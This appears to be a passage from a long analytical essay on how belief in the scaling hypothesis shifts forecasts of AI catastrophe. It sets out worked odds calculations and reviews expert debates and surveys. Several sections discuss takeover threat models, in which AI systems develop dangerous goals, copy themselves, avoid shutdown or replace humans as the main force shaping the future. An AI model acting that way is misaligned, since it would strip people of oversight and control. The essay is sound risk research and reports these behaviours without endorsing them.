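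If Byrnes came to accept the scaling hypothesis, most of the implications would reassure him. He would expect AGI to need visible data centres, to pass through weaker versions that people could study, and to be trained initially on human writing.

### Whether the takeoff would be sudden

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a new paradigm would not remove these reassurances. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, and says this does not depend on language models reaching superintelligence. At the time, Greenblatt tentatively gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaling them. Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects a worse version of the technology to come first and to need a great deal of compute. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone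 could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished product. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers still needed years of research to turn that core into today's systems. Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own. Byrnes answers that a part can be useful to an animal without letting a machine do anything that language models can't already do. Observers would then see nothing impressive until the machine was nearly complete.

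Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers would mix human data into a brain-like system because this would make it useful sooner, and that its progress would be smoother as a result. Byrnes thinks the human data would hinder the system. For example, if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would probably slow her learning. This is a good argument against one crude way of copying people, but Greenblatt's argument requires only that some way of using human data works.

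Even Go supports a sudden takeoff less than Byrnes suggests, because programs took years to pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that a system like AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. At the recent 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute, that increase would take about 1.4 to 2.4 years. But if the first working system needed only ten chips, a large company could supply 300 times as many the same day. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether far more compute would already be available than the first working version needs.

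Greenblatt's position seems stronger on this point, since the most capable AI systems so far have been expensive at first and become cheap later. Greenblatt puts the chance of the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, at about 3%, and the chance of some jump worth at least two years of normal progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research at about 10%. Greenblatt also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, because it would be expected on a gradual path but not in Byrnes's story. Greenblatt thinks this evidence favours the slower path by about two to one, which would lower a 50% estimate of sudden takeoff to 33%, but a 90% estimate only to 82%.

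### How soon a successor could arrive

Another commenter accepts for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, and sees this as very good news. In the commenter's view, people expect AGI soon because language models have been so successful, and without them there would be no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

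The main reply is that experiments at the scale of a human brain have recently become affordable. A brain performs very roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the price might fall to $30,000 within five years. Many more researchers could then test whether an algorithm learns as a person does. The commenter asks why one lifetime should be the relevant amount, when evolution used vastly more computation to produce the brain. The person defending shorter timelines gives weight to both amounts and estimates about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress with language models stalls, which is still substantial but well below what believers in scaling expect.

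Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a certain size, one form of the rule gives

chance of the next one within *x* years = x ÷ (t + x)

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The rule gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years. Alexander argues that sceptics who think AGI needs one more advance of either size should therefore accept about a 25% chance that it arrives almost as soon as believers in scaling expect.

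The rule's estimate depends on which past breakthrough is chosen. If AGI needs an idea as fundamental as the multi-layer network of 1967, the rule gives a 25% chance of one within about 20 years. This is the chance of an advance of that size, which may not be enough for AGI. If the next one has a one-in-three chance of leading to AGI, the 25% falls to about 8%. Alexander argues that even if good ideas become harder to find, progress should not slow, because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

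Alexander's second argument is that progress would pause only briefly if scaling stopped working. While language models keep improving, no leading company has much reason to risk switching to a replacement. If they stalled, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had, after which progress would continue from where it had stopped. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, but they now have the data centres to scale a replacement faster. Extrapolating from language models would therefore give the best forecast even if they never become AGI. On this view, accepting or rejecting the scaling hypothesis barely changes the expected date of AGI, so it has little effect on estimates of catastrophe through timelines.

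This is plausible if one of the available proposals works. Alexander gives no particular reason to think one will, and a long stall might also scare off the investors who pay for the data centres. The argument also does not establish how dangerous the replacement would be. If it were only as capable as the language models it replaced, developers could keep many of their tests and safeguards, but Byrnes expects a system that would make most of them irrelevant.

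### Language models and the search for a successor

If AGI requires an algorithm that has not been discovered yet, language models could bring it forward by helping researchers find that algorithm. As an illustration, suppose researchers working without language models had an invented 3% chance of finding it each year, or 26% over ten years. If language models doubled the pace of the search, the ten-year chance would rise to 46%, and if they tripled it, to 60%. Someone who is certain that language models will never become AGI could therefore still have good reason to expect AGI sooner because of them.

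Byrnes doubts that language models will help this much. *Foom & Doom 1* puts them in the same category as Google and programming software, which make researchers more productive but don't do the research. METR's study of Anthropic offers some support for each side. It attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI but did not find that AI could replace the company's researchers.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is a harder case for Byrnes, who used it in 2025 to illustrate how an important problem can long stay unsolved even if the solution is simple. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making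 AI". Byrnes's comparison to search engines now looks too dismissive, because search engines do not help prove theorems in this way.

If Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm needs very little compute, a company could speed up the search by having thousands of AI agents train candidate algorithms and check what each one learns. But Byrnes also thinks that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until it was almost finished, so the agents would get little feedback on whether they were getting closer. They would have to rely on judgement, and language models were weak at research design in METR's tests.

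The success of language models can also delay a successor, because it attracts money and researchers that might otherwise have gone toward finding a new method. This effect would weaken if language models stopped improving but were still very useful for research. Companies would then have a reason to look for a new method, and much better tools for finding one than they had in 2020.

Faster discovery would be especially dangerous if safety research did not speed up as well. Byrnes supports using language models for safety work, but expects them to remain ordinary productivity tools. He thinks a brain-like AI able to do useful alignment research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to solve alignment, so the period in which such AIs could help would be very short. Byrnes also fears that campaigns against language models will benefit researchers trying to replace them,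 who can present their work as the safer alternative.

### High risk on any path

Yudkowsky thinks the danger is very high whether or not scaling works. A decade or two ago, he typically described a small team whose AI improved itself within days, weeks or months, using little compute. His 2025 book with Soares reaches a similar conclusion about AI made with today's techniques. Christiano has criticised Yudkowsky for expecting superintelligence to come from a small group instead of a large industry. This criticism of the forecast is fair, but it is weaker against the claim that people don't know how to align a superintelligence, whoever builds it.

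Yudkowsky and Byrnes differ about what would make takeoff fast. Yudkowsky emphasises AI's ability to do AI research much better than people can. Byrnes replies that an AI good enough for this would already have the general ability that makes it dangerous, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the process. This explains why progress in language models alarms Yudkowsky more than Byrnes. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky compared the situation to a company that has produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet fit for weapons but shows that the company's process works. He gave no date, but warned of a threat in the "unpredictably immediate future".

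Someone who shares this view has little reason to change their estimate of catastrophe given AGI when they accept the scaling hypothesis, because they think the risk is about as high either way. Evidence that some kinds of AI are easier to align than others can change that estimate. Liron, who is also very pessimistic, found that the coding agent Claude Code would carry out a task and then stop and wait for the next command. Liron had expected such agents to be harder to build and became slightly less pessimistic, but doubted that the behaviour would last in more powerful systems.

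The table shows how accepting the scaling hypothesis would affect each person's estimates if their other views stayed the same. The last two columns follow from the arguments above and are not forecasts these people have made.

| Person | AGI without scaling | Danger without scaling | Change in estimate given AGI | Change in estimate for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Perhaps within a decade | Low | Up | Up |
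| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow change over decades | Manageable | Small | Small, unless they also expect faster change |
| Byrnes | About 2030 to 2050 | Very high | Down | Up or down |
| Yudkowsky | Unpredictable | Very high | Small | Up, if AGI becomes more likely to arrive by then |

Byrnes's ten-year estimate could rise or fall because AGI would become more likely to arrive in that time but less likely to cause a catastrophe. The estimate would rise only if the chance of arrival grew by a larger factor than the danger shrank.

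## Combining the effects in a worked calculation

The condition for Byrnes's ten-year estimate to rise applies to everyone else too. Anyone who has put a number on each effect of the hypothesis can calculate whether their own estimate rises, though the numbers are mostly guesses.

### When the estimate rises

Let *a* be the probability that AGI arrives by a certain date, and *c* the probability that it then quickly causes a catastrophe. The estimated probability of catastrophe by that date is a × c. Many published estimates have this form, with *c* divided into further steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the chance of transformative AI by the chance that AI takes over and the chance that this AI is misaligned or resists correction, all within a stated period. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, based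 on a 65% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would be feasible by then and a chance of about 8% that the remaining steps to catastrophe would follow.

Now let S be the case in which scaling is enough to reach AGI, and N the case in which it is not. Accepting the hypothesis raises the estimate by a date if a(S) × c(S) is greater than a(N) × c(N), or equivalently if

c(S) ÷ c(N) > a(N) ÷ a(S)

For example, if AGI by 2050 is half as likely without scaling, the estimate by 2050 falls only if scaling makes AGI less than half as dangerous. The estimate given AGI rises or falls depending only on whether c(S) is larger or smaller than c(N). The two estimates therefore move in opposite directions if scaling makes AGI somewhat less dangerous but much more likely by 2050.

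### An example with five effects

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Take a(S) as 95% by 2050, a(N) as 50% and c(N) as 25%.

These starting values are within the range that people use. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. It also cites forecasting markets that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Those forecasts average over S and N, so a forecast for N alone should be later. For the probability of catastrophe if AI takes off at full speed, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses 25% and 75% as its lower and upper cases, and also labels them illustrative.

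The five effects multiply the odds of catastrophe rather than its probability, because multiplying a probability can give a result above 100%. Multiplying a probability of 80% by 1.5 gives 120%, whereas multiplying the equivalent odds by 1.5 gives a probability of 86%. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333.

| Effect of scaling | Multiply the odds by | Odds so far | Risk given AGI so far |
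|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point, c(N) | | 0.333 | 25.0% |
| Less time to prepare | 1.5 | 0.500 | 33.3% |
| Opaque, trained systems | 1.2 | 0.600 | 37.5% |
| Gradual progress | 0.6 | 0.360 | 26.5% |
| Need for compute | 0.8 | 0.288 | 22.4% |
| Resemblance to humans | 0.6 | 0.173 | 14.7% |

Together the effects multiply the odds of catastrophe given AGI by about 0.52, which lowers the probability from 25% to c(S) = 14.7%. The probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 50% × 25% = 12.5% without the scaling hypothesis and 95% × 14.7% = 14.0% with it. Someone with these views who comes to accept the hypothesis should therefore think a catastrophe by 2050 slightly more likely, even though they now think AGI much safer.

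Few people move from complete disbelief to complete belief. If *s* is the probability that scaling is enough, the estimate of catastrophe by 2050 is an average of 14.0% and 12.5%, weighted by *s* and 1 − *s*. Raising *s* from 50% to 90% increases the estimate from 13.2% to 13.8%. Dividing this figure by the overall chance of AGI by 2050 gives the estimate conditional on AGI by then, which falls from 18.3% to 15.3%. This conditional estimate is lower than a simple average of 25% and 14.7% because AGI is more likely to arrive by 2050 if scaling works.

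### Changing the inputs

The small rise by 2050 depends on the assumption that AGI is much less likely without scaling. If a(N) is 70% instead of 50%, accepting the hypothesis lowers the estimate from 17.5% to 14.0%. The effect changes from a rise to a fall when a(N) passes about 56%. That is only six percentage points above the assumed value, and a(N) is a forecast about AI that nobody has invented yet.

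The result is just as sensitive to the reassuring effects:

| Change to the example | Risk given AGI, c(S) | Estimate by 2050 with scaling |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Gradual progress multiplies the odds by 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| No effect from resemblance to humans | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| No effect from resemblance to humans or gradual progress | 32.4% | 30.8% |

Without scaling, the estimates are still 25% given AGI and 12.5% by 2050. If gradual progress had a slightly stronger effect, the estimate by 2050 would fall. Someone who expects neither gradual progress nor human-like AI to help should raise both estimates, more than doubling the one by 2050.

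Eli Lifland's forecasts give a rough check on the factor for preparation. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland 2022), he put the risk at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030 and at 50% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060. Those are odds of 1.5 and 1, a ratio that matches the factor in the example. But Lifland was also allowing for other differences between early and late AGI, such as how many warnings people would get and how willing developers would be to cooperate.

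*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) implies a larger factor. Its guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. The risk would then be 45% in 2027 and 25% in 2047, so superintelligence arriving 20 years earlier multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 2.5. In the example, that would raise c(S) to about 22% and the estimate of catastrophe by 2050 to about 21%.

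The starting risk matters too. With c(N) at 75%, the upper case in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same five effects lower the risk given AGI to 61%, and the estimate by 2050 rises from 37.5% to 58%. Halving the odds removes nearly half of a small probability but much less of a large one, so a pessimist gets less reassurance to set against the earlier date. With c(N) at 5%, the estimate by 2050 stays at about 2.5%. (Byrnes, also a pessimist, would reject these factors, since he thinks scaling is the safer route.)

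Nobody has measured any of the five factors. If each is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. That puts c(S) between about 7% and 30%, and the estimate by 2050 between 6% and 28%. The example therefore cannot establish whether belief in the scaling hypothesis raises or lowers the estimate. It is more useful for finding which input two people disagree about.

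### Effects that depend on one another

Multiplying the factors assumes that each has the same effect whatever the others turn out to be. If all five errors ran in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 7.6 instead of 2.5, and c(S) could be anywhere from 2% to 57%. Carlsmith similarly warns that people may treat his six premises as less correlated than they are, because they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. When he replaced his best guesses with low and high ones, his 5% estimate widened to a range of about 1% to about 40%.

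Time to prepare and gradual progress are correlated. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, finds that takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to develop, and easy AGI also tends to come sooner. So if AGI arrives early and leaves little time to prepare, progress is also likely to be less gradual and give less warning.

Splitting S into two equally likely cases shows how much this could matter. If AGI is easy, lost preparation multiplies the odds by 2 and gradual progress multiplies them by 0.9. If it is hard, the factors are 1 and 0.3. The factors still average 1.5 and 0.6, but the risk given AGI is 25.7% in the easy case and 5.4% in the hard one, for an average of 15.6% instead of 14.7%.

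The difference is larger for a near date. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive by 2031 if it is easy to build and has a 40% chance if it is hard, for an average of 70%. Multiplying 70% by 14.7% gives a 10.3% chance of catastrophe by 2031. Working out the two cases separately gives 13.9%, because AGI that arrives so early is probably the easy kind, which is more dangerous.

The link between early AGI and a fast takeoff can also reverse. Davidson finds that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI earlier because AI that can speed up research appears sooner. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. So someone who is sure how hard AGI is, but not how soon weaker AI will start to help with research, should expect early AGI to come with a slow takeoff, while someone who is unsure of the difficulty should expect it to come with a fast one.

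Some of the factors also overlap. The claim that developers will have no large stock of unused compute is part of the case for gradual progress and also supports the compute factor. If the factor for gradual progress already includes the whole effect of the compute factor, the compute factor should be 1. The risk given AGI is then 17.8%, and the estimate by 2050 is 16.9%.

### How the date changes the answer

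The upward effect on the estimate in the example comes mostly from timing, so it depends on the date chosen. The table keeps c(N) at 25% and c(S) at 14.7%, and uses invented chances of arrival for four periods.

| Period | AGI without scaling, a(N) | AGI with scaling, a(S) | Estimate without scaling | Estimate with scaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By 2031 | 10% | 70% | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 95% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
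| By 2100 | 80% | 98% | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| Ever | 95% | 99% | 23.8% | 14.6% |

In this calculation, someone who comes to accept the scaling hypothesis without changing their beliefs about danger should quadruple their estimate of catastrophe by 2031 and cut their all-time estimate by more than a third. Over all time, AGI probably arrives whether or not the hypothesis is true, so an earlier date adds risk mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

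Lifland's 2022 forecast has the same feature. Weighting the risk in each period by the chance that AGI would arrive in it gave about 50% overall, but just over 5% by 2030, because he gave AGI only a 9% chance of arriving by then. If he had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, and had kept his 60% risk estimate for that period, his estimate of the risk by 2030 would have risen elevenfold, but his overall estimate only from about 50% to 60%.

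Estimates that are far apart can also move closer when they cover a longer period. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, who spent eight weeks discussing the risk in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Part of the convergence comes from the broader second question, which also counted large falls in population and very low well-being.

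Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics of this kind do not accept the assumption that a catastrophe would follow soon after AGI, so for them, bringing AGI forward by 20 years need not bring the danger forward by as much.

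The calculation also treats the danger as a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* distinguishes a step risk, which comes all at once with an event such as the creation of superintelligence, from a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. If AGI instead carried a risk of 1% a year, the risk by 2050 would be 18% if it arrived in 2030 and 5% if it arrived in 2045. Expecting AGI earlier would then raise someone's estimate of the risk by 2050, even if they had always been certain that AGI would arrive by that date.

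### Predictable updates

The calculation applies to someone who changes their mind about scaling. Someone who already expected scaling to work has included its consequences in their estimate, or should have, so a new model that performs as expected gives them little reason to change that estimate.

Carlsmith explains why in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His example uses GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be

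0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% today because the danger still feels remote, but expects to put it at 50% once they have used the model, they are making a mistake now, because they already know most of what they will learn.

This limits how much more worried anyone should expect to become. The chance that an estimate will ever grow *x*-fold should be at most 1 in *x*, so someone at 1% should give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies the limit to a sceptic about doom who has seen the scaling laws and expects GPT-6 to be on trend. If the sceptic thought a model at least that impressive was more than 50% likely, its arrival cannot justify doubling their estimate.

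In the 2050 example, suppose a new model's results had a 90% chance of occurring if scaling is enough and a 50% chance if it is not. A doubter who gave the scaling hypothesis a 20% chance should now give it 31%, and their estimate of catastrophe given AGI by 2050 falls from 21.7% to 20.3%. A believer who gave it 95% moves to 97%, and their estimate falls from 15.0% to 14.9%, less than a tenth as far as the doubter's.

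Estimates should sometimes move in a predictable direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which a boat travelling down a river has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. The risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers should expect to find no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. In the same way, a believer who estimates a 14.0% risk of catastrophe by 2050 can expect to reach 14.7% when AGI arrives if they learn nothing new about how dangerous it is, but they cannot expect to reach 50%.

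Larger changes require a surprise. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* illustrates this with pandemics that start in laboratories. Someone who gives equal weight to two theories, one putting the chance of such a pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%, should estimate the chance at about 21%, and raise it only to 27.5% if one happens. The essay allows for large changes when an event seemed almost impossible or reveals a flaw in someone's whole picture. By that standard, the AI Futures Project had good reason to move its dates in November 2026, because METR's findings had been very unlikely under its August model. But the findings were about speed, so they should change a believer's *a* for near dates, and their *c* only through the time lost and the faster takeoff.

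An estimate can also change because someone has thought more carefully. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up research and not because of new data. After Carlsmith published his 5% estimate, he noticed that it implied a risk of only 8% if the systems he was worried about were built, and that he expected to be much more frightened than that when they were. He soon more than doubled his estimate, a change that by his own rule should have had less than a 50% chance of happening. He thinks people in this position should just say "oops" and use the better number.

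## What surveys and scaling proponents' own estimates show

Surveys can show whether people who accept the scaling hypothesis tend to worry more or less about AI catastrophe than people who reject it. Few surveys have asked the same people about both, and those few used loose wording or small samples. Most people have also never worked out an estimate of catastrophe as carefully as Carlsmith did, and even his first estimate was inconsistent with his other beliefs.

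### NLP researchers in 2022

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the 480 respondents, the published results cover the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who had done so.

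In the survey, 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the largest misjudgement in the survey. 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Even if this group included everyone in the 17%, most of its members did not agree with the statement about scaling.

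The researchers also looked for opinions that go together, using principal component analysis, which finds combinations of answers that vary together from person to person. They named each combination, or component, and listed the five answers or personal details with the largest weights:

| Component | Variation explained | Strongest answers and their weights |
|---|---:|---|
| Scaling Maximalism | 11.7% | Text-only models can understand language (0.36); models trained on images and other data can too (0.29); the carbon footprint is not a major concern (0.29); the field does not focus too much on scale (0.28); linguistic structure is unnecessary (0.26) |
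| Concern about Fast Progress | 5.5% | AGI is an important concern (0.48); recent progress is a step towards AGI (0.38); releasing easily misused systems is unethical (0.28); the carbon footprint is a major concern (0.26); revolutionary social change is plausible (0.24) |
| Deep Learning Pessimism | 5.2% | Research on explainable models is on the wrong track (0.33); so is research on interpreting black-box models (0.32); most NLP research is dubious science (0.28); an AI catastrophe is plausible (0.25); the field's future impact is not good (0.23) |

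In this analysis, fear of a catastrophe is associated with a low opinion of the field's research, not with enthusiasm for scale. Some respondents may have expected unreliable AI, rather than AGI, to cause a disaster. In their comments, a few described a minor AI system making a mistake during international tensions.

The contrast between the components could still be small. The catastrophe answer is not in the top five for Scaling Maximalism, but it could have a weight of up to about 0.26 there, and its weight in Deep Learning Pessimism is only 0.25. Together, the three components explain less than a quarter of the variation in people's answers.

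The direct correlation between the scaling and catastrophe answers would be more useful, but the researchers published it only as a coloured square in a chart. They did print figures for the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scaling–catastrophe pair is not on that list, so its correlation is no stronger than about 0.28 in either direction. Belief in scaling could therefore account for at most about 8% of the variation in how people ranked on the catastrophe question.

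A milder belief about scaling was associated with more worry. Michael and colleagues report that 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, and that this answer correlated positively with finding a catastrophe plausible, but they do not report how strongly. The correlation could arise because people worry more when AGI seems closer, or because some people take every question about AGI more seriously than others do.

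"Plausible" is also vague. One respondent may use it for a 1% chance and another for a likely event. Of those who expected the field to have a good effect on the world, 32% still found a catastrophe plausible. Many of them presumably thought it possible but unlikely.

### Safety researchers and other experts in 2025

A later survey found a clearer pattern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of AI catastrophe.) Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average answers to four of the statements were:

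| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers had the most confidence in existing methods and were also by far the most worried, but there were very few of them. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten people. Perhaps only seven answered these questions, since each of the group's averages is a whole number divided by seven (3.57 is 25 ÷ 7, for instance). Most of the group came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

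People also choose their jobs partly because of these beliefs, which can make the beliefs look linked when they aren't. Imagine 100 experts, of whom half believe in scaling and half are worried about AI, with no connection between the two. If only the 25 who hold both views become safety researchers, all the safety researchers will believe in scaling and be worried. Among the other 75 experts, only a third will hold each view. A survey that compared the two groups would find a strong association, even though believing in scaling had made nobody more worried.

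Correlations between individual respondents' answers would help separate these explanations. Field charted the strongest correlations, which connect beliefs about catastrophic risk, self-preservation, AI's goals and turning AI off. The statement about existing methods is not on the chart.

The written answers suggest why the association might be weak. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained that people assume warnings about catastrophic risk are only about language models. Both rejected a simple link between language models and catastrophic risk, but only the first seems reassured by the weakness of current methods.

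### Agreement on powerful AI without agreement on catastrophe

People who expect very capable AI can still disagree widely about the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried group and the sceptics both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, but the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

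Dividing these estimates by each group's estimated chance of powerful AI (88% and 90%) gives a risk, given powerful AI, of about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The sceptics' figure is more than 170 times lower, and none of the difference comes from doubts about whether such AI is possible. If a sceptic of this kind became certain that scaling would lead to powerful AI by 2100, that alone would raise their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

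The groups disagreed about what would happen once such AI existed, including how soon it would far surpass humans, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group compared the arrival of AI to that of humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction.

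The estimates also depend on the definition of catastrophe, which covered extinction, or a collapse that would keep the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control would not count.

The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the sceptics and the worried group only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities were less useful. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment.

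During the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, so a success for scaling indirectly made them less worried.

### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Most AI researchers still doubted the scaling hypothesis well after GPT-4's release. A March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder, 67% of them worked in academia and 53% were in North America. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

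*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents to the same survey would put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 53% doubted scaling and also preferred this more cautious goal (76 + 77 − 100). But someone can want an acceptable balance of risks because they are worried about bias or accidents, so this result is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

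In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the survey, but declined after reading the questions because many seemed to assume a doomer's point of view. If other sceptics did the same, the median is too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group asked about catastrophic outcomes in four ways and got a median of 5% from three and 10% from the fourth. This is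 a good answer to doubts about the wording of any single question, but it does not address the bias that could arise if sceptics refused to take part.

Dates for AGI were much less stable. Respondents to the same survey gave a median of 2047 when asked about AI that could do every task, and 2116 when asked about the full automation of every job. If most people calculated their risk estimates from a date, one might expect those estimates to be just as unstable. The typical 5% was probably a general impression of the danger, which a new belief about scaling might not change.

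### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The closest thing to a test of how people update comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Forecasters gave one estimate for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and one for a world in which it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

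| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimate for 2050 is five times as high, as one would expect if AGI arrives sooner. More surprisingly, the estimate for 2100 is also five times as high. If speed only brought the same danger forward, the two estimates should nearly meet by 2100, because a world with slow progress would have 70 more years to reach the same abilities.

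AGI might never arrive in the slow world, but this could explain the whole gap only if it were very likely. If AGI causes all the risk, and has a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 in the slow world and a 100% chance in the rapid one, then the risk given AGI is 2.9% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. So the typical expert probably also thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives quickly. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

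Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. The experts' median estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They expected such warnings to be fairly common but disagreed about whether people would learn enough from them.

Someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis should usually assign a higher probability to rapid progress. If they raise that probability from 20% to 60%, the experts' figures imply that their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. This calculation leaves out any reassurance specific to scaling, such as the human-like character of language models, because the panel's scenarios describe what AI can do, not how developers build it.

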